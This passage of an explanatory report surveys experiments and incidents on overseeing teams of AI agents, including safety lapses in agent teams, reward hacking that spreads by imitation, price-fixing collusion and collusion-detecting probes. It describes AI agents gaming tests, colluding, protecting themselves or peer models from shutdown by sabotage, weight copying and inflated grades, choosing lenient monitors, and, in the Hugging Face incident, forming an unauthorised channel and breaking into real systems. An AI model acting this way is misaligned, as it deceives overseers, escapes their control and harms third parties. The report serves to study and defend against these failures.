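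No program can both stay within the budget and catch 95 per cent of the sepsis cases. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. The budget is enough to treat only 14 patients, so a program that stays within it misses at least half the cases. Catching 95 per cent means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how to trade one against the other.

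The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. A program could score 100 per cent by treating everyone, so a higher score isn't always better. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore tested whether a team made the same trade-off as a single agent running the same model. The single agent was their standard because it has had safety training and sees the whole problem.

The basic team had the project manager and eight coders mentioned earlier, and each coder worked on one module of the program. The coders shared their files but could not message each other. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, running each about 30 times in each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6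 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

### Attempts to close the gap

All nine agents could post and read messages in a group chat. The manager began by explaining who was doing what and how the modules fitted together, and coders could then ask questions or raise problems.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried requiring a reviewer to approve each module before its coder could finish. In one version every coder had a designated reviewer, in another the coders reviewed each other's work, and in a third the manager reviewed everything. They tried each version with ordinary instructions and with instructions to test the safety of the whole system. None of the six arrangements reliably closed the gap.

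They also tested two ways of assigning responsibility for safety, and neither reliably closed the gap. Under distributed responsibility, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and was told to fix any problem it saw, whichever module caused it. Under centralised responsibility, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.

Making one coder the safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. In a separate test, the manager wrote a safety document for all the coders before dividing up the work. A final arrangement used both the lead and the document.

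The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the basic team's safety score.

| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Safety document | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 15.9 | −0.6 |
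| Lead and document | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 |

Only the combination worked reliably across the models. With Mythos Preview, it raised the score well above the ordinary single agent's. This isn't necessarily excessive caution, because the score stayed between those of the two single agents used as standards, the ordinary one and one given two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. The combination also helped in the worst tenth of runs, which matters for oversight because a good average can hide a few disastrous runs.

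### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to do what each would have done alone. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, saw that it was failing patients and tried to fix it. The model had to support each finding with a quotation.

Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the finished program less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Some agents said another agent should deal with it, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others ignored it.

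A statistical analysis then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Averaged across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 18.4 points after the analysis took account of testing, to 16.8 after it added discovery, and to 3.9 after it added attempts to fix the problem. Together the three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the single agents' advantage and 76 per cent of the improvement from having a safety lead.

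The safety document seems to have worked differently. The three behaviours explained only 6 per cent of its benefit, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made coders more cautious within their own modules. This would explain why the document and the lead worked well together.

The 84 per cent figure estimates an association, because the researchers randomly assigned the team arrangements but not the behaviours. Agents that happened to be careful in a run might have tested more and also produced a safer program for other reasons. The annotator also knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its reading even though it had to provide quotations.

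### Why review and escalation fell short

The statistical analysis did not include the review arrangements, so explanations of why they failed are partly inference. A module can be correct on its own even when the finished program sends dying patients home. Reviewers with safety instructions had to consider the whole system, but they could only approve a coder's submission or request changes to it. If the fault lay in how several modules worked together, it was unclear which submission to reject.

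A coder had to notice a problem before escalating it to the manager, and coders working on separate modules had little reason to run the whole program. The manager had no file-editing tools, so it then had to arrange the repair through a coder.

The failure of distributed responsibility is harder to explain by a lack of information or authority. Each coder had much the same duty as the safety lead and permission to fix problems in any module. But seven others did too, so a coder could reasonably expect one of them to test the finished program. The lead may also have been helped by having safety as a specific assignment, while the other coders had it as an extra duty alongside a module.

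In the payment company, two coders who had each deleted one copy of the refund lookup could both pass a review of their own modules. A safety lead would send the same refund request through the finished system twice, see two payments and restore the lookup. A lead with that much access could also do harm alone, so the company could let it edit only a working copy and require a separate check before release. The experiments provide little evidence about this danger, because all the agents, including the leads, were cooperative.

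### News recommendations and consulting

In the second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of them misinformation. They had to keep misinformation to 5 per cent of the list and reach five million views. No list of 50 articles could meet either target. The 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views in total, and 72 per cent of them were misinformation. Only 45 articles were legitimate, so at least five of any 50, or 10 per cent, had to be misinformation.

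Teams again recommended more misinformation than single agents, but the pattern across models was different. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's safety on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its safety on another, even with the same model.

The lead and document together were again the most reliable remedy, although a gap of 8 points remained with Opus 4.6. On average, the lead alone added 1.5 points to the basic team's safety score, the document alone added 5.3, and the two together added 8.5. Testing, discovery and attempted fixes explained 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage, a result that was not statistically significant. Agents discovered harm in about 7 per cent of the basic team's runs, compared with 27 per cent on the sepsis task. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results well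 but these results poorly.

In the third test, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients. Some requests were ordinary, while others involved predatory lending or evading sanctions. A model graded how ethical the proposals were, using Anthropic's published principles for Claude. With Opus 4.1, teams scored lower than single agents. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the whole team raised the team's score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Some gaps appeared with Opus 4.7, and smaller ones with the other models.

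Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and every team consisted of copies of one model. They also chose tasks on which earlier work had found a difference between teams and single agents. The results therefore show that the problem can occur and that a lead can help, but not how common the problem is.

### Reviewers that approve without checking

In that earlier work, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the coding teams already had a form of peer check, since another coder had to approve each piece of work. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. In one run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation in the recommendations. Its reviewer had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without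 mentioning the inconsistency.

In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Their colleagues ignored these emails and left the senders off later ones. When some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others carried on without them. A team can therefore continue work that a single agent would have stopped by refusing. The payment company could prevent this by sending objections to a channel that the other agents can't close, and by holding the work until somebody has answered them.

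Refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the difference in ethics scores between single agents and teams using Opus 4.1. When single agents did not refuse, their proposals were also less harmful than the teams'. Human raters who read 74 proposals without knowing their source also scored the single agents' proposals higher, with an average of 0.72 out of 1 compared with 0.38 for the teams'.

Shen and colleagues then generated 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents. Some were hierarchies, some had one agent at the centre, and others were flat or random. The difference between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on the structure. This fits the sepsis results, where the basic team already had a manager at its centre and still neglected safety. Putting an agent at the centre seems to matter less than giving some agent the responsibility and the power to prevent the harm.

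With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap in ethics scores fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but remained at about 0.14 for news recommendations. Srinivasan and colleagues later found large gaps on the sepsis task with still newer models, in a somewhat different set-up, which suggests that the improvement doesn't reliably last.

Shen and colleagues found no general gap with OpenAI's models, but this is weak reassurance. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams barely functioned.

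### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal, but agents that belong to different people may compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The coordinator did the work itself, so the comparison is more about how to organise work than how to oversee it.

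In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result and the teams achieved 30 per cent. Teams that could not exchange messages achieved 7 per cent. Larger groups also left more agents idle. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen.

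Some agents shut down or reduced other users' jobs without permission. Teams using GPT or Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those using Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a supervisor that looked only at the group's total output would have seen it as an improvement.

Adding a lead helped groups of every size, even when it could only give advice. When told to rank jobs by value, the lead helped groups of four and eight do better than the coordinator. But a lead was not the right remedy in another test, where personal assistants shared a food order or a travel booking. One user had a special request, such as an early meal because of medication. The assistant placing the order had nearly always received the request but often acted before reading it.

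Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases, both unchanged and with several changes. With Opus 5, 45.5 per cent of the unchanged reruns succeeded. The success rate rose to only 47.4 per cent when only a lead could place the order, but to 73.1 per cent when software blocked the order until the assistant had read its messages. The payment company could similarly block a release until the agent responsible has read every outstanding objection, which would cost very little.

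In a third test, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic. Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent when they were instructed to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and complete the booking before ending the call. The coordinator scored 84.3 per cent without these instructions. Clear rules can remove some of the disadvantage of having separate agents.

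### Tiers and hybrids

A tiered design sends difficult cases up a hierarchy of checkers. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on a hospital, with agents playing roles such as nurse, physician and specialist across three tiers. Each agent assesses the risk, states its confidence and says whether to escalate the case. Any one agent can start an escalation, but the next tier may reject it and send the case back. A final agent reads all the opinions and makes the decision.

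With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tiered system gave appropriate responses to 64.6 per cent of a set of difficult medical prompts, compared with 60.6 per cent for a debate among models. That difference is about as large as the reported uncertainty. On medical triage, the tiered system scored 62.0 per cent and the best alternatives scored 57.1 per cent. A single model playing all the roles did worse on both tasks, at 57.9 and 55.1 per cent, so using separate agents probably helped somewhat.

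Removing the first tier did the most damage, though the comparison is a little uneven because the first tier had three agents and the top tier only one. But Kim and colleagues also changed the order of the models. Putting the strongest model in the first tier worked almost as well as using it in every tier, while putting the weakest first was less safe. This suggests that the cheap hybrid described earlier, in which three peers screen work for a stronger supervisor, may be less safe too.

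The system lost accuracy as the researchers added agents instructed to understate risks and resist escalation, but it remained safer than two other medical systems. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy on triage cases from 40 to 60 per cent.

In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee compared central, distributed and hybrid control on 50 reading-comprehension questions. The central version checked only the final answer. In the distributed version, each of three agents checked its own work after every step and tried again if the check failed, so there were no peer checks. In the hybrid version, the system's confidence determined whether it ran a check.

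The distributed version took 102 seconds per question, while the central version took 22 and the hybrid 21. Task completion scores were similar, at 0.82, 0.81 and 0.77 respectively. The distributed version explained its reasoning more clearly, with a transparency score of 0.55 compared with 0.37 for the other two. Most of the extra time came from checking more often, so the experiment doesn't show that peer checks would be slower than a supervisor making the same number of checks.

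Skipping checks when an agent is highly confident saves time, but it would be a poor rule for the payment company because the refund agent was confident that the lookup was redundant. In the hospital system, agents often asked for human review even when they were highly confident, mostly because they judged the risk to be high. A rule that sends every change to the refund code for review would catch the deletion no matter how confident the agent was.

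## Experiments on collusion and the spread of misconduct

Peer checks work only if an agent that notices a problem objects to it. Suppose an agent at the payment company reviews the change that deletes the refund lookup and approves it. It may have missed the fault, but there are at least four other explanations. The reviewer and the refund agent may have an explicit agreement to approve each other's changes. They may be coordinating tacitly, with each reviewing the other leniently although neither proposed it. The reviewer may be imitating other agents whose similar deletions were approved. Or it may see the fault but be reluctant to act against another model, for example because a bad report would get that model shut down.

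Explicit agreement and imitation need different remedies. Cutting off private messages makes it harder for agents to agree explicitly, but it does little about imitation, because an agent only needs to see other agents' work to copy it.

### Price-fixing with and without messages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. Customers in such a game buy from the cheapest seller, and all the agents paid the same wholesale price, so undercutting should have pushed prices down towards that cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

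Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because strong competition also brings sellers with equal costs to the same price, but under collusion that price stays further above cost. An auditor reading the agents' messages would find the agreement in the first version of the game, but would have only the prices as evidence in the second.

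Copies of one model may coordinate tacitly without watching each other, because they tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Reviewers that run the same model could similarly settle on the same lenient standard without conspiring, so an investigator would find no conspiracy.

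### Cheating by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on imitation with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, usually by returning the wrong answer that the test required. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

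Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, every agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code from the previous round, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents given this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that were not given it.

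Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

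Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or just because it shows them a method that works. The effect of the sentence about acceptance supports the first explanation, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. But agents also copied many cheats labeled "rejected", which showed them a method without giving permission. Both explanations are probably partly right.

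### What rejecting a cheat prevented

In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied a cheat when the record stated that it had been accepted. The share fell to 68 per cent when the record also stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author.

Vaid also tested an AI reviewer that read the code instead of relying on the tests. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A different agent then saw each cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", but 59 of these 172 agents still cheated. It isn't clear how many did so because of the example, since between 0 and 44 per cent of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated with no example to copy, depending on the set-up.

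The same reviewer would presumably reject most of the new cheats too, but each attempt is another chance for one to get through. If the reviewer has a 1 in 172 chance of missing each cheat, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of 59 is about 29 per cent.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, an agent posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule. After this warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, but 82 per cent did when it had already been accepted. In another experiment, where the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note placed above an honest agent's code in the record had almost no effect. The payment company should therefore deliver objections as messages and wait for them before it marks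 a change as accepted.

The largest experiment had 12 networks of 256 agents. Over several rounds, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when the planted honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

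Imitation may not explain all of that difference. In a separate experiment, agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail, and correct code kept failing around the agents in the networks. The spread also depended heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated.

Seeing an accepted cheat had some lasting effect on agents. When they moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had seen one cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. Restarting an agent therefore seems to remove most of the effect, as long as the cheat isn't still in the shared record.

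Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but the experiments didn't test this. The payment company could keep rejected changes where reviewers but not coders can read them.

### Misconduct that passes between models

Different models can also learn misconduct from each other. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they learned to trick the software that runs the tests. One trick was to add a configuration file that marks failed tests as passed. The researchers then gave other models examples of the resulting code as references. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 85 per cent of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent. GPT-5.5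 used it in fewer than 1 per cent, but in 25 per cent of cases where its first attempt failed and it could try again.

This is nearly the reverse of Vaid's ranking, where the OpenAI models cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't. The model versions and the kinds of cheating differed, so neither experiment is a good reason to treat one developer's models as immune.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a trick keeps spreading after the agent that introduced it has left. Suppose each agent sees *k* submissions that passed the tests. It copies the trick with probability *θ* if one of them contains it, and solves the task honestly with probability *u* if none does. While the trick is rare, its share of passing submissions is multiplied in each round by

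*R* = *kθ* / *u*.

If a small share *x* of submissions contains the trick, an agent shown *k* references sees an example with a probability of about *kx*. If it copies an example it sees with probability *θ*, it submits a copy with probability *kθx*. Dividing by *u*, the rate of honest passes, gives the trick's new share, so the share grows by a factor of *R* = *kθ/u* each round. With five references and a 10 per cent chance of copying, *R* is 1.25 on a hard task that agents solve 40 per cent of the time, and the trick spreads. On an easier task that they solve 80 per cent of the time, *R* is about 0.6 and the trick dies out. Vaid's problems are an extreme case, because no honest solution could pass. Cheating would probably spread more slowly through ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

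A message without any code can influence agents too. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave similar impossible tasks to 420 teams, each made up of one scripted teammate and three agents running the same model. When the teammate said nothing, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated. The rate was 66.2 per cent when the teammate said it had cheated, and 55.7 per cent when it said it had left the test failing and reported the problem.

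These averages combine models that behaved very differently. Among DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, 78 per cent cheated with a silent teammate, 98 per cent after the confession and 45 per cent after the honest message. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did, usually before the teammate had spoken. An honest example can therefore influence other agents too, but only those that haven't yet decided what to do.

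### Whom agents believe

A warning or a confession helps only if the other agents give it the right weight. Anthropic tested this in two ways. In one test, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. The reports overlapped, so the agent could find the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

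The other test measured whether a group would listen to a member with information that nobody else had. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

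These results suggest that a group discussion at the payment company could easily overlook what the ledger agent knows about the refund lookup, and that one supervisor with every agent's notes would do better. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical helps them resist a liar but also makes them less willing to believe a lone witness.

Agents can usefully check each other's work when a claim is easy to test. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that developers use to measure a model's work. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

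The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents, but roughly half of them were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Within that code, the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find more than using either alone. The experiment is a working example of hybrid oversight, but it compares a group with separate agents, so it can't show how much the peer review or the arbiter contributed.

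### Reporting and protecting other models

Ozer and colleagues also checked whether agents told the user that their teammate had confessed to cheating. The two Claude models disclosed the confession in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports, and the other five models in 0 to 20 per cent. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team chat made little difference. Across all models, 31 per cent reported the teammate with this notice and 29 per cent without it.

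The other models may have had low rates for reasons other than protecting a colleague. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message, so it had nothing to report. Most agents running the other four models had also cheated, and nobody had asked them to report on others. Ozer and colleagues found that agents hardly ever challenged the teammate directly. The chats of the 140 teams with a confession contained only 11 messages in total, though the instructions had told agents not to discuss their tasks. Agents that objected nearly always did so in their reports to the user, which a central supervisor could read but peers would not see.

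*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether models would protect another model from being shut down. In one scenario, described in Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI. The prompts only informed models of past interactions with the other AI and never told them to protect it.

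All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other AI. They deliberately introduced errors, changed settings to disable the shutdown, pretended to comply, or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. They did this even for an AI that had been uncooperative, but more often for a cooperative one. The highest rate was 99 per cent, which may not be typical.

The behaviour most relevant to peer review occurred when one model graded another. Fortune (2026) reports that some graders inflated the scores of weak performers to keep them above the threshold for shutdown. Some changed scores only when nobody appeared to be watching, and otherwise graded accurately. A payment company that replaces any agent with too many rejected changes could create the same situation for its reviewers.

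The reason models do this is uncertain. According to another article in Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models might be following patterns in human writing, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might feel "something resembling AI solidarity". *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of self-preservation, offers some evidence against solidarity. Agents resisted a cost cut in 51 per cent of cases when it would remove the agent itself, and in 64 per cent when it would remove an ordinary tool. In another test, agents labelled data for training a lie detector. They mislabelled deceptive examples 21 per cent of the time if the detector would monitor the agents themselves, compared with 7 per cent if it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

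Models can also be hostile to copies of themselves. Anthropic had three copies of one model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies stopped one another's programs and disabled one another's accounts, though nearly all the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Whatever the motive for protecting other models, a reviewer will probably grade more honestly if it doesn't know what will happen to the agent it grades.

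### Detecting collusion from the centre

If peers don't report collusion, a central observer might still detect it. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, 2026) used probes to score each agent's internal activations. A central monitor then combined the scores, for example by checking whether some agents stood apart from the rest. The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions in which they had told some agents to collude.

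The researchers then tested the probes on blackjack. One agent counted cards and told a partner when to raise its bet, using a code the two had invented before the game and disguised as ordinary table talk. For each of four open models, the best way of combining the scores ranked a colluding game above an honest one at least 99 per cent of the time. Models that read the conversation did much worse. According to the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

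The probes transferred only partly to cases where agents colluded without being told to. In one set of these cases, a text monitor would also have had little to find, because agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 transcripts. Rose and colleagues conclude that probes trained on instructed collusion may miss some signs of spontaneous collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that collusion probes mostly detect that an agent has been told to collude, whether or not it obeys. They tested this on about 4,000 simulated committee discussions and code reviews. In each discussion, agents talked for four rounds and then voted, and colluders had secret instructions to push the option that the evidence didn't support. They also describe three pitfalls in evaluating detectors.

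Scoring a discussion after the vote can overstate how useful a detector is. A rule that flags any committee where somebody voted for the colluders' option looks almost perfect, but it detects nothing before the vote, when an alarm could still prevent the harm. AI judges that read the discussion ranked colluding groups as more suspicious than honest ones 97 per cent of the time after the vote and 67 per cent before it.

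Another pitfall is to compare colluders only with agents that never received the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instructions and refused. Rose and colleagues' type of probe could not distinguish the agents that refused from colluders. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt a different published detector, which looks for unusual internal states. The table shows how often their version flagged each kind of agent.

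| Agent | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluder | 88% |
| Received the instructions and refused | 85% |
| Coordinated in private for an honest reason | 76% |
| Ordinary committee member | 19% |

A payment company that used this detector would suspect agents that turned down a corrupt offer almost as often as agents that accepted one. It would also suspect most teams that had a legitimate private discussion.

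The third pitfall is to assume that a probe outperforms text monitors because the monitors read badly, when the text itself may contain too little evidence. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. Even a classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Most of the attempts with no public argument failed, so a public record is more useful for detecting successful collusion than failed attempts.

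Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe on agents that all received the same instructions and could choose whether to collude. The probe detected the agents' decisions to some extent, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent it caught only 45 per cent of attempts. At those rates, if one group in 1,000 colludes, only about one in 23 of the probe's alarms would be correct. Honest groups that coordinated in private caused the worst false alarms.

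Detecting the instruction can still be useful, for instance if an attacker has slipped it into an agent's input. But a company that rents a closed model can't use probes, and probes don't replace reading what the agents write. In cases where agents colluded openly without instructions, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a classifier based on word counts ranked the cases correctly 89 per cent of the time.

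### Supervisors that side with the agents

The graders that protected other models show that a supervisor can be drawn into collusion without the secret payments that economists worry about. Vaid's reviewer is more encouraging, since it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. It ran gpt-5.6-luna, the same model that readily copied accepted cheats, so a model's conduct as a worker is a poor guide to its conduct as a reviewer.

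A supervisor's judgment also depends on what it can see. Hu and colleagues found that separate reviewers blocked most cheats, though they also rejected some honest work. Most reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the tests. Several orchestrators also gave more work to the cheating agent than to an honest version of it, because they could see its record of passed tests. In both cases, the agent influenced its overseer just by scoring well. The payment company's supervisor should therefore judge the code and run its own tests before it learns the official result.

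Agents shouldn't choose their own supervisor. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), most models given a choice of monitor picked the most lenient one available, usually an AI or a junior employee. When they chose an AI, they cited its efficiency.

Using different models makes it more likely that at least one agent will refuse to join in. Claude Opus 5.5 would have reported the faulty test in a team where every gpt-5.6-luna agent cheated. But tricks also spread between models from different developers. In 60 mixed teams that Ozer and colleagues tested, 72 per cent of agents cheated after a teammate confessed, compared with 60 per cent when the teammate said nothing. With so few mixed teams, the results show only that variety didn't obviously protect them.

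Restricting channels also has limits. The pricing agents needed only a public list of prices to collude, cheating spread through shared code, and in the Hugging Face incident agents created an unauthorised message channel. A ban on all messages would also stop the warnings that reduced cheating in Vaid's networks from 30 to 12 per cent. It would probably be better to restrict private messages between coders and reviewers, and to let every agent warn the supervisor, which can pass the warning on to the whole group before anyone accepts the change.

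## What incidents with deployed agents show

Researchers choose the teams and rules in laboratory experiments, but in July 2026 a much larger group of agents formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and intended each agent to work alone. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

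OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and why. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account. The agents were still being tested and had no customers, but they broke into real systems.

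### How the group formed

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a store of software packages that they all used. On 8 July one of them left a request for help there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved.

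The agents soon worked out the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test, and concluded from it that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the imaginary grader worked, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding clues. The group seems never to have corrected the mistake. Its members had relied on the same paper and nearly all ran the same model, which probably explains why having a thousand agents didn't help the group catch it.

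About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that were active when it took off and had already spent at least four hours on the message board. Over 90 per cent of these took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already exploring how to cheat. The 533 were therefore probably more willing than average to join in before they read any messages, so their behavior doesn't mean that nine in ten agents would join any attack.

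### A hierarchy among equals

Nobody had given any of these agents authority over the others. About ten hours after the first message, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder handed over its notes. The newcomer reasoned that it should delegate, "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The recipients passed some of the work on, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

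The newcomer also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would help the group but probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent promised to do this and then tried to put it off. Another urged it to "please honor commit", and it apparently went ahead.

Other agents took over as coordinators once the attack on Hugging Face began. One of them had just made the discovery that opened up Hugging Face's servers. Agents seem to have gained influence because they had time, notes or a useful discovery, none of which made them better judges of whether the work was harmful.

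Agents probably didn't join mainly because of the hierarchy. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't check the AI's labels closely. One agent also used its peers' example as an excuse. It admitted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents in laboratory experiments similarly copied accepted cheats.

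OpenAI suspects that the habit of collaborating came partly from training in which agents work together through an official tool. A company that relies on peer checks therefore can't assume that its agents will stay equal. If the payment company's agents can message each other, one may start directing the rest without being asked to. The company could catch this early by logging which agent assigns work to which.

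### Holds, vetoes and permissions

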